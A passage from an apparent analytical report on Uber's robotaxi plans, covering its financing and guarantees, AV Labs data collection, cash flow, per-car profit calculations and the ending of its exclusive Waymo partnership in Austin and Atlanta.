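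A guarantee can have a similar effect even if Uber never owns the cars. Suppose an investor buys 1,000 cars only after Uber promises that each will be worth at least $20,000 in four years. If they then sell for $8,000 each, Uber owes the investor $12 million.

Uber's promise to buy vehicles is therefore the clearest break with its old model, in which it never had to guarantee a carmaker that its drivers would buy a certain number of cars. It has now promised that it or its fleet operators will buy at least 35,000 Lucids, provided Lucid meets certain conditions. Uber would avoid most of the cost if a fleet operator bought them, but it bears the risk that none will.

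The change is much smaller relative to the whole company. Spread over five years, $10 billion would be $2 billion a year. That is about six times what Uber spent on property and equipment in 2025, although part of the $10 billion will go on shares. But it is less than 1% of what customers spend through Uber, which was running at about $240 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Even if Uber owned all 120,000 robotaxis, its fleet would be roughly a quarter the size of Hertz's, which has around half a million cars. Uber says a record 10.2 million people drove or delivered for it in the second quarter.

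Uber would remain an asset-light company with an asset-heavy robotaxi business for at least the next few years. How long that business stays asset-heavy depends on whether other investors will own the cars without asking Uber to guarantee their returns.

### What does Uber supply itself?

Uber also plans to arrange much of the work that drivers now do for themselves. Khosrowshahi's list in August included fleet operations, charging, financing, insurance and dealing with regulators, as well as finding passengers. He wants Uber to become the world's leading "commercialization platform" for self-driving cars. A software company could then supply its system and leave most of the rest of the business to Uber.

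In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo owns the cars, runs the self-driving system and provides roadside assistance. Uber is responsible for the depots and for cleaning and repairing the cars, and it has hired a fleet company called Avomo to do this work. With no driver in the car, depot staff have to check for spills and forgotten belongings, and a dirty sensor can take a car out of service. If the cleaning takes longer than Uber planned, Uber or Avomo presumably bears the cost, even though Waymo owns the cars.

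Uber also said in February 2026 that it would spend more than $100 million on fast-charging sites for self-driving cars, beginning in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Dallas. It has agreed to guarantee some charging companies a minimum level of use. This costs Uber little if its cars and drivers use the chargers enough, but otherwise Uber presumably has to make up some of the shortfall, much as it would with an unused robotaxi.

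Insurance may be where Uber has most to offer a small partner. It already arranges cover for billions of trips and has years of claims records showing what ride-hailing crashes cost. But those records don't capture the risk that one software fault could affect a whole fleet of robotaxis, since every car runs the same software.

If each of 1,000 cars had a 2% chance of a serious claim in a year, an insurer would expect 20 claims. If the crashes were unrelated, as they mostly are with human drivers, there would be between 11 and 29 claims in about 95% of years, and 40 would be almost unheard of. But a faulty software update that doubled every car's risk would raise the expected number to 40. Adding more cars with the same software wouldn't spread this risk, but insuring several partners with different software would. That gives Uber some advantage over an insurer with one robotaxi company as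 its customer.

### AV Labs

Uber's AV Labs team is the closest the company has come to developing self-driving technology since it handed its research unit to Aurora. Uber says it isn't trying to build its own driving system again. Khosrowshahi says the team's hundreds of sensor-equipped cars can collect millions of miles of data a month. That is plausible, since 500 cars each driving 150 miles a day would cover about 2.3 million miles a month.

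He explained the reasoning on Uber's August call. Software that learns from data needs examples of rare situations, which engineers call the tail. Each partner now has to collect its own, so ten companies may each drive for months to record a few dozen examples of the same situation. Uber can collect the data once and give it to all of them. It can also focus on situations that matter for ride-hailing, such as double-parked cars outside a concert hall or a passenger waving from the wrong side of the road.

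Most driving is uneventful, so the recordings are of little use until someone finds the interesting parts. AV Labs identifies and labels particular situations so that partners can retrieve them. For example, an engineer whose car hesitates around ambulances could ask for recordings of a thousand ambulance encounters and train the software on those.

The data will be less useful to some partners than to others, because a partner's cameras may sit at a different height or cover a different angle, and software trained on one set of sensors often does worse with another. Uber's answer is to record more than any one partner needs, so that each can use the parts that fit its own car. But the recordings can't show how a partner's software would have behaved, or how other drivers would have reacted to it, so each company still has to test its own cars.

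Sharing the data widely also keeps any one partner from gaining much of an advantage over the others. That suits Uber, which wants several suppliers good enough to compete with Waymo, but the strongest partner might prefer its rivals to collect their own data.

### Uber's money first, other people's later

Uber has indicated that it plans to own cars early and bring in other investors later. In November 2025, then finance chief Prashanth Mahendra-Rajah said the company would "lean in with our balance sheet early on" to establish the economics of robotaxi fleets, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*, a summary of that month's call. His successor, Krishnamurthy, said in August 2026 that Uber would use its balance sheet "selectively" and was working with outside financial firms on how they could invest.

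If Uber runs the first cars for two or three years, it can show lenders how they performed. A bank that lends against an ordinary car knows roughly how long it will last and what it would fetch at auction, but nobody has comparable records for a Gravity that drives itself all day. Without those records, a lender would have to assume the worst about repairs, income and resale value, and would charge more for the loan.

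Uber could then use a sale and leaseback, which airlines have long used to pay for aircraft. Suppose Uber buys 1,000 cars for $75 million, runs them for a year, then sells them to an investment fund for $60 million and rents them back. Uber gets most of its money back and can put it toward the next 1,000 cars. The fund might borrow much of the $60 million, and a good record would make that borrowing much cheaper. If the fund borrowed the whole sum, paying 7% interest instead of 12% would save $3 million a year, or $3,000 per car.

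The fund will probably want protection, though, especially in the first deals. Uber might have to promise a minimum rent, guarantee the resale value or agree to absorb the first losses. Any of these promises would help attract investors but leave Uber with more of the risk it was trying to sell. Investors may also want only the cars in the best cities, in which case Uber would keep the ones it is least sure about.

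Uber does not appear to have announced a financing vehicle of this kind by early December 2026, though Khosrowshahi said in August 2025 that the company was talking to banks and private equity firms. The delay isn't very surprising, because Uber expects only about 700 driverless cars on its app by the end of the year, and Waymo owns many of them. If there is still no deal once a few thousand cars have been running for a year or two, that would suggest outsiders don't like what the records show.

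### Can Uber afford it?

Khosrowshahi says strong cash flow from Uber's core business makes the robotaxi spending possible, TechSpot reported. Uber's free cash flow was $10.1 billion in the year to June 2026. FinancialContent reported that free cash flow was 17.2% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which works out at about $2.5 billion. It was $2.2 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *Uber Technologies (UBER) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Free cash flow for the year to September 2026 was therefore about $10.4 billion.

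Uber could not spend all of that on cars, because it aims to use about half of its free cash flow to buy back its own shares. The table shows the buybacks alongside the robotaxi plan in three cases: the $10 billion spread over five years, over three years, and over three years with Uber's cash flow 25% lower.

| Billions of dollars a year | Five years | Three years | Three years, with weaker cash flow |
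|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow before the plan | 10.4 | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Share buybacks, at half of that | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Robotaxi plan | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Left over | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Uber could pay for the plan in all three cases, but the last would leave little for anything else, and Uber also intends to buy the rest of Delivery Hero. In the second quarter, it spent about $4 billion on an economic interest of roughly 37% in the company. At the same average price, the remaining 63% would cost almost $7 billion, and buyers usually have to pay more per share in a takeover offer than they paid for their first shares. Uber plans to complete the purchase in the second half of 2027, using its existing resources and new debt.

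Lucid's mid-size robotaxi and the first Rivians aren't due until 2028, so Uber should have paid for Delivery Hero before it makes its largest car purchases. Uber can also borrow, though it expects to keep its total debt below two times a measure of annual earnings. That measure is probably adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. Secwatch.observer put Uber's adjusted EBITDA at $3.0 billion for the third quarter. At that rate, it would be $12 billion a year, and the debt limit would be about $24 billion, including existing debt.

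Uber has less money to draw on than its savings suggest. It had $5.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, down from $9.1 billion nine months earlier. It separately reported $12.5 billion of investments, mostly stakes in listed companies, which are usually easy to sell. But that total probably includes much of the $4 billion Uber spent on Delivery Hero shares, which it doesn't intend to sell. The value of the rest can change quickly. Uber recorded a gain of $1.6 billion on its stakes in the second quarter and a loss of $476 million in the third.

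Buybacks are easier to cut. Uber spent $3.0 billion on them in the first quarter and only $510 million in the second, when it wanted the money for Delivery Hero. Its board had authorized about $16 billion more, but Uber didn't have to use it. In August Krishnamurthy said that buybacks would return to their usual pace within months. If robotaxis needed more money sooner than expected, Uber would probably cut buybacks first.

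The main danger is that Uber's cash flow might weaken just when it needs to buy more cars. If Waymo expands quickly without Uber, it will take some of Uber's passengers and leave Uber more dependent on cars it has to finance itself. Krishnamurthy gave some reason to think this would happen slowly, because Uber's 20 largest US cities account for only 30% of its US gross bookings and 25% of its US profits. Robotaxi companies have mostly started in large cities, so most of Uber's US profits come from places they will take longer to reach.

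Uber has cut some jobs in 2026, but its explanation doesn't connect the cuts with robotaxis. Krishnamurthy said in August that Uber had reduced staff by 10% to 20% in a couple of organisations after reviewing their structure, and that the savings were modest. He attributed slower hiring elsewhere partly to AI tools, which had doubled the code each engineer produced. Uber planned to put some of the savings back into its marketplace. A company with $10 billion of annual free cash flow wouldn't need small job cuts to pay for the plan, although managers facing a large new expense may well look harder for savings.

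### When will it show up in profits?

Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, asked in August how the $10 billion would affect Uber's profit margin. Krishnamurthy said there would be an effect but did not estimate it. Uber's headline results in November didn't list the cost of robotaxis separately, but they included a forecast of $3.13 billion to $3.23 billion in adjusted EBITDA for the fourth quarter. That is above the third quarter's figure, so Uber evidently doesn't expect robotaxis to reduce its earnings much this year.

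The effect on Uber's profit will depend on how it spends the money. Buying shares in a partner doesn't change profit until the shares gain or lose value. Depot rent and cleaners' wages reduce profit straight away, while a car's purchase price reduces it gradually through depreciation, which spreads the price over the years Uber expects to use the car.

If Uber used each $75,000 car for five years and then got nothing for it, each car would depreciate by $15,000 a year. For 2,000 cars that comes to $30 million a year, about half a percent of Uber's operating profit in 2025. For 35,000 cars it would be $525 million, or 9%, and for all 120,000 it would be $1.8 billion, or almost a third. These figures don't include the fares the cars would bring in, which may or may not cover the depreciation.

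Operating profit is a fairer guide for investors than adjusted EBITDA because it counts both depreciation and rent. Adjusted EBITDA leaves out depreciation but counts rent under an ordinary lease, so a car that Uber owned would look much cheaper than an identical car that it rented. If Uber sold cars to a fund and rented them back, its adjusted EBITDA could therefore fall even if it had got a good deal.

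Free cash flow has a different gap because it falls when Uber buys a car but not when it buys shares in a carmaker, even though Uber spends cash in both cases. Uber could invest $1.25 billion in Rivian without reducing its reported free cash flow.

### What do investors think?

Uber's shares barely moved at first on 4 November, when the company published its third-quarter results and its forecast of more than 2,000 driverless cars in 2027. By the afternoon they were up 4.4% at $71.26, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.4% on Q3 2026 Earnings Report Day* (2026). The rise is only weak evidence that investors liked the robotaxi forecast, because they also learned that day that operating profit had risen 30%.

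Szumski, Morningstar's analyst, thinks partnerships in which others own the cars would be best for Uber. His doubts about how Uber will deploy robotaxis offset his optimism about its delivery business. He valued the shares at $76 after the results and rated the uncertainty of that estimate "very high".

Other analysts on Uber's August call seemed to have similar worries. Post asked about margins, and Mark Mahaney of Evercore ISI asked when share buybacks would return to normal. Shareholders are used to Uber making money from other people's cars and returning much of it to them. Some would rather Uber stayed out of the business of owning cars, in which Hertz went bankrupt in 2020.

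The spending could still be reasonable as insurance. Uber was worth about $136 billion in November, so the whole plan would cost about 7% of its market value, spread over several years. If robotaxis eventually replace most drivers in large cities and Uber has no cars of its own to offer, it could lose far more than that. An investor who thinks this is a serious possibility might consider the $10 billion worth spending even if the cars themselves earn a poor return.

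Uber's valuation suggests that many investors take the threat from robotaxis seriously. At $136 billion, the company is worth about 13 times its annual free cash flow, a low multiple for a business whose bookings are growing by 20% a year. The multiple is understated, because free cash flow leaves out the shares Uber pays its staff and includes cash set aside for future insurance claims. Even so, investors seem to doubt that the cash will keep growing for long, and competition from robotaxis is probably one of the main reasons.

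## Can a robotaxi earn back its cost?

In November 2025 Khosrowshahi said that self-driving cars were "not profitable today" and probably wouldn't be for a few years, according to Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). To make a profit, a car has to give enough rides, at a high enough fare, to cover some costs that continue even when it is empty. The calculation for one car on one day is:

Daily profit = trips × (fare − cost per trip) − fixed daily costs

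The cost per trip includes electricity, cleaning, tolls and any fee for the self-driving software. The fixed costs, which the owner pays whether the car gives 30 rides or none, include the car, its insurance, depot space and remote staff.

### The price of the car

Uber hasn't said exactly what it will pay for the Lucid Gravity. Khosrowshahi gave a range of $70,000 to $80,000 on Uber's August call, but that may not include the sensors and computers. The cheapest ordinary Gravity sells for about $80,000 in the United States, so his range looks low for a finished robotaxi, even with a discount for a large order. The Financial Times estimates about $100,000 with Nuro's sensors, which may be closer to the full cost.

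A $75,000 car that works 330 days a year for five years, and is then worth nothing, costs about $45 per working day. That is $1.62 a trip at 28 trips a day, or $3.03 at 15. For a $100,000 car, those figures rise to $2.16 and $4.04.

Some rivals expect to pay much less. *Booking.com of robotaxi*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, puts Baidu's RT6 at $28,000 to $30,000 and Waymo's target at under $50,000. At 28 trips a day, the RT6 would cost about 63 cents a trip.

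### One car for one day

Robotaxi companies publish few of their other costs, so any worked example needs a lot of assumptions. This one assumes that a passenger pays $20 for a 5-mile ride and that the car drives 3 miles empty between passengers.

| Cost | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $45 a day | $75,000 over five years, with no resale value |
| Interest | $9 a day | Assumes 8% a year on half the price, the average amount owed |
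| Insurance | $60 a day | Assumes half of what Gridwise's estimate implies for 28 rides with human drivers |
| Depot space | $20 a day | Assumption |
| Remote staff | $30 a day | Assumes one person per 20 cars, at $40 an hour for 15 hours |
| Total fixed costs | $164 a day | |
| Electricity | $0.80 a trip | 8 miles, at 3 miles per kilowatt-hour and an assumed 30 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Tyres and repairs | $0.80 a trip | Assumes 10 cents a mile |
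| Cleaning | $1.00 a trip | Assumption |
| Tolls and city fees | $0.50 a trip | Assumption |
| Self-driving software | $3.00 a trip | Assumption |
| Uber's platform fee | $4.30 a trip | Typical share of a $20 fare |
| Total cost per trip | $10.40 | |

With 28 trips a day, the car makes 28 × ($20 − $10.40) − $164, or about $105. With 15 trips it loses $20, and it breaks even at just over 17 trips.

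The table lists Uber's platform fee as a cost because Uber would also earn that fee if a human drove, so the $105 is the extra profit from using a robotaxi. Adding back the $45 set aside for the car gives $150 a day to repay the $75,000, which would take 500 working days, or about a year and a half. This omits the cost of preparing each new city, which could be large compared with the income from the first few dozen cars.

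The $20 fare is reasonable for an American city. ThePricer, a consumer site, cites a study from late 2025 in which the average Waymo ride in the Bay Area cost $19.69. It also gives Waymo's pricing formula for Las Vegas, under which a 5-mile, 15-minute ride would cost $22.39. Figures from secwatch.observer imply that Uber's customers worldwide spend only about $14.60 per trip, though that average includes deliveries.

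Sacra's *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization* says Waymo keeps about 63% of its San Francisco fares after paying the costs that vary with each trip. On a $20 fare, those costs would be $7.40, compared with $6.10 in the example, excluding Uber's fee. This is a rough and weak check on the example's costs, because Waymo does not publish its costs per ride and has no outside software company to pay.

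### Is that cheaper than a driver?

On a typical $20 ride, about $11.50 goes to the driver and $4.20 to insurance, for a total of $15.70. At 28 trips a day, the robotaxi in the example costs $11.96 per ride, which is $3.74 less than the driver and insurance. At 15 trips a day, it costs $17.03 per ride, or $1.33 more.

Saving $3.74 a ride would matter a great deal to Uber. Krishnamurthy said in August that the ride business had an operating margin of 7.6%. If he meant 7.6% of gross bookings, Uber makes about $1.50 on a $20 ride.

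But more than half of the saving comes from the assumption that a robotaxi costs half as much to insure. Waymo's safety record makes that plausible for Waymo's cars. Nuro has no comparable record for the Gravity, so an insurer may charge much more at first.

The software fee is just as uncertain, because Uber hasn't said what it will pay Nuro. If Nuro charged $6.74 a ride instead of $3, Uber would save nothing. Software companies have years of development costs to recover and will want a large share of what Uber saves on drivers. Uber's best way to keep the fee down is to have several good suppliers, which may be worth more to it than a cheaper car.

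Undercutting drivers with robotaxis will be hardest where drivers earn little. Uber said that drivers and couriers earned more than $24 billion in the last quarter of 2025, when it was handling about 15 billion trips a year. That is roughly $6.40 a trip worldwide, including deliveries. A robotaxi that costs $12 a ride can't compete with a driver who earns half that, although depots and remote staff should also be cheaper in poorer countries.

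### Empty miles, slow trips and worn-out cars

An empty mile costs about 20 cents in electricity, tyres and repairs, but the lost time usually costs more. At 20 mph, the 5-mile ride takes 15 minutes and the 3 empty miles take 9. If passengers need another 6 minutes to get in and out, each trip takes half an hour, and 28 trips take 14 hours.

Halving the empty miles would save 30 cents a trip, or about $8 a day. It would also free enough time for five more trips, worth almost $50, if there were riders to take them. A parked car uses almost no electricity, but its owner still pays the $164 while earning no fares.

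Slow driving also reduces the number of trips. Khosrowshahi acknowledged in August that self-driving cars are somewhat slower than human drivers. If each trip took 35 minutes, the car could give only 24 rides in 14 hours, and its profit would fall by $38 a day.

A busy car also wears out sooner. At 28 trips of 8 miles each, it would drive 224 miles a day, or about 370,000 miles in five years. If the Gravity lasted only 250,000 miles, it would need replacing in less than three and a half years, and its cost would rise from $1.62 to $2.40 a trip. A car that gave 15 rides a day would drive fewer than 200,000 miles in five years, so its cost would stay at $3.03 a trip. The busier car would still cost less per trip, but the saving may be smaller than the simple calculation suggests.

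### Fares matter more than the price of the car

The next table shows how the daily profit changes when one assumption changes and everything else stays the same.

| Change | 15 trips | 20 trips | 28 trips | Trips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$20 | $28 | $105 | 17.1 |
| Fare of $23 | $25 | $88 | $189 | 13.0 |
| Fare of $16 | −$80 | −$52 | −$7 | 29.3 |
| Car costs $50,000 | −$2 | $46 | $123 | 15.2 |
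| Car costs $100,000 | −$39 | $9 | $86 | 19.1 |
| Car lasts three years | −$51 | −$3 | $74 | 20.3 |
| Insurance costs $120 a day | −$80 | −$32 | $45 | 23.3 |

The two alternative fares come from Uber's estimates of what its rivals charge. In February 2026 it said that self-driving rides in San Francisco generally cost at least 15% more than an equivalent ride on UberX, its standard service, while those in Los Angeles cost about 20% less. Uber also estimated that each robotaxi in Los Angeles gave about half as many rides as one in San Francisco.

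On these assumptions, a Gravity could do very well in San Francisco but lose about $80 a day in Los Angeles. Uber has a reason to make its rivals' results in Los Angeles look poor, but even a much smaller gap between the two would affect which cities are worth entering.

A $4 fare cut lowers a busy car's earnings by $112 a day, more than twice the daily cost of the car. Lower fares would attract more riders, but probably not enough to make up the difference. At $16, the car would need 48 trips to make the original $105, which would take all 24 hours at half an hour each. If robotaxi companies compete hard on price, riders could end up with most of the saving from removing the driver.

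A safety operator would turn every profit in the table into a loss, because 14 hours of work at $25 an hour costs $350 a day. Uber's services that still carry operators are therefore useful mainly for testing and for winning over regulators and riders.

### Are the cars really that busy?

At Khosrowshahi's figure of mid-20s to low-30s trips a day, the car would be comfortably above the break-even point. In February, Uber had estimated that Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta each gave about 30% more rides than robotaxis in other major markets, and more than twice as many as those in Los Angeles.

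These numbers are believable. Waymo was giving about half a million rides a week in April 2026. If it had 3,000 cars, about the number in its December recall, each car averaged about 24 rides a day. Waymo had probably added cars by then, so the true average may have been a little lower.

A fleet of tens of thousands would be less likely to stay so busy. Uber can offer a few hundred robotaxis to a very large number of riders, so there is nearly always someone nearby who wants one. Uber also decides which rides to send them. In February, customers in those cities could not yet choose a robotaxi directly, so Uber could keep the cars busy by giving them suitable rides first while human drivers waited.

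The number of trips can also make a service that covers a small area look more successful than it is, because rides there tend to be short and cheap. Thirty rides at $12 bring in less than twenty at $20, and they involve more pickups and drop-offs.

Uber's best reply is that trips per car remained "remarkably stable" as it added cars in Austin and Atlanta, but it also enlarged the service areas, which brought in more riders. A better test would be to add cars without enlarging the area and see whether trips per car fell.

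### Busy at six, idle at noon

Demand for rides varies widely within a week. Uber says that in Austin, a typical Monday has about 45% of Saturday's demand, and the quietest part of a day has about 5% of the week's peak. If a fleet averaged 30 trips per car on Saturday and trips fell in the same proportion on Monday, each car would average fewer than 14 and lose money that day.

Suppose people in a city want 100 rides an hour for six hours overnight, 600 an hour for most of the day, and 2,000 an hour during four rush hours. Each robotaxi can give two rides an hour. The table shows how three fleets would do with the $20 fare and the costs above.

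| Robotaxis | Rides they give per day | Trips per car | Daily profit per car | Daily profit for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11,400 | 38 | $201 | $60,200 |
| 500 | 13,000 | 26 | $86 | $42,800 |
| 1,000 | 17,000 | 17 | −$1 | −$800 |

A fleet of 1,000 cars could handle the evening rush alone, but 700 of them would sit idle at noon. A fleet of 300 would be fully busy at noon, but human drivers would have to give 1,400 of the 2,000 rides an hour at six o'clock. Real fleets would give fewer rides because cars and passengers are often in different parts of the city.

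Each car beyond the first 300 gives only eight rides a day, all during rush hour. Those rides contribute $77 towards fixed costs of $164 a day, so the car loses $87. It would lose money even if Lucid supplied it for free, because insurance, depot space and remote staff cost $110 a day. These losses are the economic case for Uber's hybrid network of robotaxis and gig drivers.

The argument is weaker if fares rise when demand is high. At a rush-hour fare of about $31, the extra cars in the example would break even. Uber often raises prices at busy times, partly because it has to pay drivers enough to work then. Robotaxi companies could also use idle cars for deliveries or offer cheap rides at noon. A fleet could therefore be somewhat larger than midday demand requires and still make money.

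There is some evidence from San Francisco that companies without human drivers have trouble with peaks in demand. Uber estimated that customers of other robotaxi apps there waited at least 25% longer than its own customers at busy times. It also said that those apps' cars had too few passengers in quiet hours and that the cars' owners were spending more on promotions. This is what one would expect from a fixed fleet, but the estimates come from a competitor.

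Uber plans to start with the steady demand for rides that exists even at quiet times, according to *优步 (UBER.US) 2025年第四季度业绩电话会*, a summary of its February 2026 earnings call. As vehicles get cheaper, Uber expects to add enough to serve more typical levels of demand.

Cheaper cars will help only a little on their own. In the example, reducing the price from $75,000 to $50,000 lowers the break-even point by only about two trips a day. For cars that make few trips to earn back their cost, Uber and its partners would also have to spend less on insurance, depots and remote staff.

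The example also helps explain Szumski's warning about driver shortages. Without enough drivers to cover the rush, Uber would have to add robotaxis that sit idle most of the day.

### What studies and companies have found

Published estimates vary widely, largely because they assume different cars and amounts of use. An older article on Robohub, a robotics site, described hypothetical small robotaxis that might cost around $10,000 each to make. It estimated that each car would bring in $35 a day and have direct costs of $16. That revenue wouldn't cover the $45 a day for a Lucid.

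In 2018 Bösch, Becker and colleagues at ETH Zurich estimated that automation could reduce the cost of an urban taxi ride in Switzerland by about 85%, but warned that cleaning could be a large expense for shared cars. In 2020 Nunes and Hernandez at MIT were much less optimistic, estimating that robotaxi rides in San Francisco would cost $1.58 to $6.01 a mile, compared with 72 cents for driving one's own older car. The Gravity in the worked example costs about $2.40 per passenger mile before Uber's fee, towards the lower end of that range.

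Recent industry accounts are more hopeful. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group article, reports tangible improvements in what each car earns and costs. Sacra calculates that a robotaxi costing under $50,000 would return about 2.5 times the capital invested each year at 55% utilisation. For a $50,000 car, that would be a profit of $125,000 a year. Waymo could make that much with about 31 trips a day at a $20 fare, because it wouldn't have to pay for Uber's app or another company's software. But Sacra puts Waymo's current utilisation at about 35%. If that is a share of the whole day, each car would need almost five more earning hours a day to reach 55%.

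The Chinese company Pony.ai has come closest to showing that a robotaxi can pay for itself. In November 2025 it said that its newest cars in Guangzhou were covering their costs, including depreciation. Each car averaged 23 rides and 299 yuan (about $42) in revenue a day. But Pony.ai's cars are far cheaper and its wages lower than an American fleet's would be, so its result is weak evidence about whether a Lucid Gravity can do the same in the Bay Area.

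A company that develops robotaxis can lose money even when each car is profitable. Alphabet, Waymo's parent, lost about $7.5 billion in 2025 on the group of young businesses that includes Waymo. The group also contains other companies, and the loss included a $2.1 billion charge for pay at Waymo. Still, Waymo's revenue from rides evidently falls far short of covering its research and expansion.

Khosrowshahi compares robotaxis with Uber's earlier new products, such as motorcycle taxis, which lost money until they had enough drivers and riders. Uber covered those losses with profits from premium rides, and he expects to do the same with robotaxis. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Uber could stop paying bonuses to motorcycle drivers at any time, but the owner of an unprofitable robotaxi still has the car. A loss of $100 a day per car would come to about $23 million a year on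 700 cars, which Uber could easily afford, but almost $4 billion on 120,000 cars.

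## Will robotaxi companies need Uber's app?

A robotaxi needs a steady supply of riders to pay for itself. Uber has about 215 million monthly customers, and its plan assumes that most companies with self-driving cars will want access to them. But Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, intends to rely less on Uber. In January 2028, it will make its own app available in Austin and Atlanta, where riders can now book its cars only through Uber.

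### Uber's argument

Uber expects many companies to develop good self-driving systems. In August, it compared these companies with the developers of large AI models. Several strong AI models now compete, although a few years ago many people thought one would beat all the others. Some are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Khosrowshahi pointed out that Nvidia had just released Alpamayo, an open-weight model for driving. A start-up could build on a model like that instead of starting from nothing.

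If many robotaxi companies succeed, each will probably have too few cars to serve a whole city well and too few riders to keep the cars busy. An app that combines their cars with human drivers could offer shorter waits.

That advantage shrinks as a developer's own fleet grows. If idle cars are scattered at random around a city, with D of them per square mile, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is 1 ÷ (2√D) miles. At 20 mph, the nearest car is on average three minutes away with one idle car for every four square miles, 90 seconds away with one per square mile, and 45 seconds away with four per square mile. If Uber had four idle cars per square mile, it would reach riders more than two minutes sooner than a very small robotaxi fleet with one for every four square miles, but only 45 seconds sooner than a fleet with one per square mile. Many riders would wait an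 extra 45 seconds for a car they preferred.

Real waits are longer, especially at rush hour, when few cars are idle and Uber's human drivers help most.

The AI comparison only partly supports Uber. A business can switch from one AI model to another quickly, and both are available almost everywhere. A robotaxi can only serve riders in the city where it operates, so Uber needs several good suppliers in the same city before it can choose between them. In most of its early robotaxi cities, it had only one. London, where Uber plans to offer cars from both Wayve and Baidu, should be a better test.

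The leading AI developers also have their own very popular apps. Uber accepts that robotaxi companies may too, but expects them to use its app as well, much as hotels sell rooms both directly and through travel sites. But a company with a strong brand can avoid such intermediaries for a long time. Southwest Airlines kept its flights off most travel websites for decades before it began listing them on Expedia in 2025.

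Khosrowshahi told analysts on Uber's August call that slow adoption gave Uber time to create "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials". He presumably meant that developers would compete for Uber's riders by offering the company good terms. That prospect gives the strongest developer a reason to stay off Uber's app.

### What would Waymo gain by leaving?

Uber's fee is the most obvious reason for robotaxi companies to leave its app. Sacra roughly estimates that Waymo keeps $12.60 of a $20 San Francisco fare after variable costs. If Waymo paid Uber's typical 21.5% fee on the same ride, it would keep $8.30. Each car would have to give about 52% more rides through Uber to earn as much.

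Uber itself estimated the benefit in Austin and Atlanta at only about 30% more rides. Assuming the same costs, that increase would justify a fee of at most about $2.90, or 14.5% of the fare.

The companies have not published their terms, and Uber may well charge Waymo less than it charges drivers. Uber also handles the depots and cleaning in both cities. Without Uber, Waymo would have to pay for more advertising and customer support. The calculation still shows why a busy fleet has less to gain from Uber than one with few riders.

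A developer could also use both its own app and Uber's, offering Uber only the cars its own customers don't need. An idle car that takes a ride from Uber earns $8.30 instead of nothing. This is the strongest part of Uber's case, because Uber has rides to give even at noon, when it can send a robotaxi instead of a human driver. But at rush hour the developer would keep most of its cars for its own customers, so Uber would get them mainly when it already had plenty of drivers.

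Small and new developers will tend to need Uber most. Their cars may drive as well as Waymo's, but fewer people will know or trust them. Uber plans to invest over $10 billion partly to make these companies strong enough that it can manage without Waymo.

### From Phoenix to Atlanta

Uber and Waymo became partners only after settling their lawsuit over trade secrets. Khosrowshahi said Uber first "had to make peace" with Waymo and then built the relationship over time, according to The Star's *Is Waymo friend or foe to Uber?* (2025).

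Waymo and Uber began a pilot in Phoenix in 2023 in which riders could book through either Uber's app or Waymo's own, an arrangement Uber now expects to become common. The pilot ended after three years, as Popa reported in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (2026). Waymo evidently didn't find Uber's extra riders essential, though one small pilot doesn't prove that the arrangement can't work.

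Uber and Waymo tested a closer partnership in Austin and Atlanta. When they announced it in September 2024, they said Waymo's cars would be available in those cities "only on the Uber app". Uber would manage and dispatch a fleet that would grow to hundreds of vehicles. A customer who requested an ordinary UberX might get either a human driver or a Waymo, at the same price.

On 24 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Waymo was considering ending the partnership. Uber then confirmed that Waymo had given notice of its plan to open its own app in both cities in January 2028. The current fleet will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract ends, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026) that Waymo had confirmed the same dates in a statement.

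Riders should therefore be able to book Waymos through either app for at least four months. Neither company has said what will happen after that. *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that Waymo had discussed internally whether to leave Uber altogether.

Uber said the end of exclusivity would also let it offer other companies' robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta, and that it would be ready to do so. It has about a year to find a partner that can run robotaxis there without safety operators.

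Uber's shares fell more than 4% on the day of the news, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*. That took more than $5 billion off the company's value, far more than a few hundred cars in two cities could be worth to it, so investors were presumably worried about what Waymo would do elsewhere.

### Two companies responsible for one ride

The Financial Times, as summarised by IT之家, also described disputes between Waymo and Uber over service quality. Waymo complained about how Uber routed its cars and how clean they were. Uber complained about limits on how it could deploy the cars, and wrote to Waymo about some that had illegally passed school buses. In May 2026 several Waymos got lost together in Atlanta, and people familiar with the matter blamed Uber's routing.

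These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to blame the other company. But the problem is plausible, because Waymo can't fully protect its reputation while another company runs part of the service. If a car arrives late and dirty, the rider may blame Waymo even though Uber was responsible for sending and cleaning it.

Uber and Waymo have also each lobbied for rules that would hurt the other. In New Jersey, Uber proposed requiring human drivers for at least 85% of rides on any robotaxi platform during a three-year pilot. Uber could easily meet that requirement, but Waymo's driverless service could not. Waymo favoured high permit fees for new robotaxi operators, which would be hardest on the smaller companies that Uber wants as partners.

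In a November interview, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, gave another reason for the company to use its own app. She said partnering made sense early on, when Waymo lacked scale, but was "a little bit of a crapshoot" for riders, who didn't know whether they would get a Waymo. She added that it was important for Waymo to have its own relationship with riders, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026).

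Uber can reduce the uncertainty by letting customers choose a robotaxi, but if many of them ask for a Waymo by name, they have less reason to use Uber's app once Waymo offers its own. Uber benefits more from customers who want the nearest car and don't mind which company made it.

### How big is Waymo without Uber?

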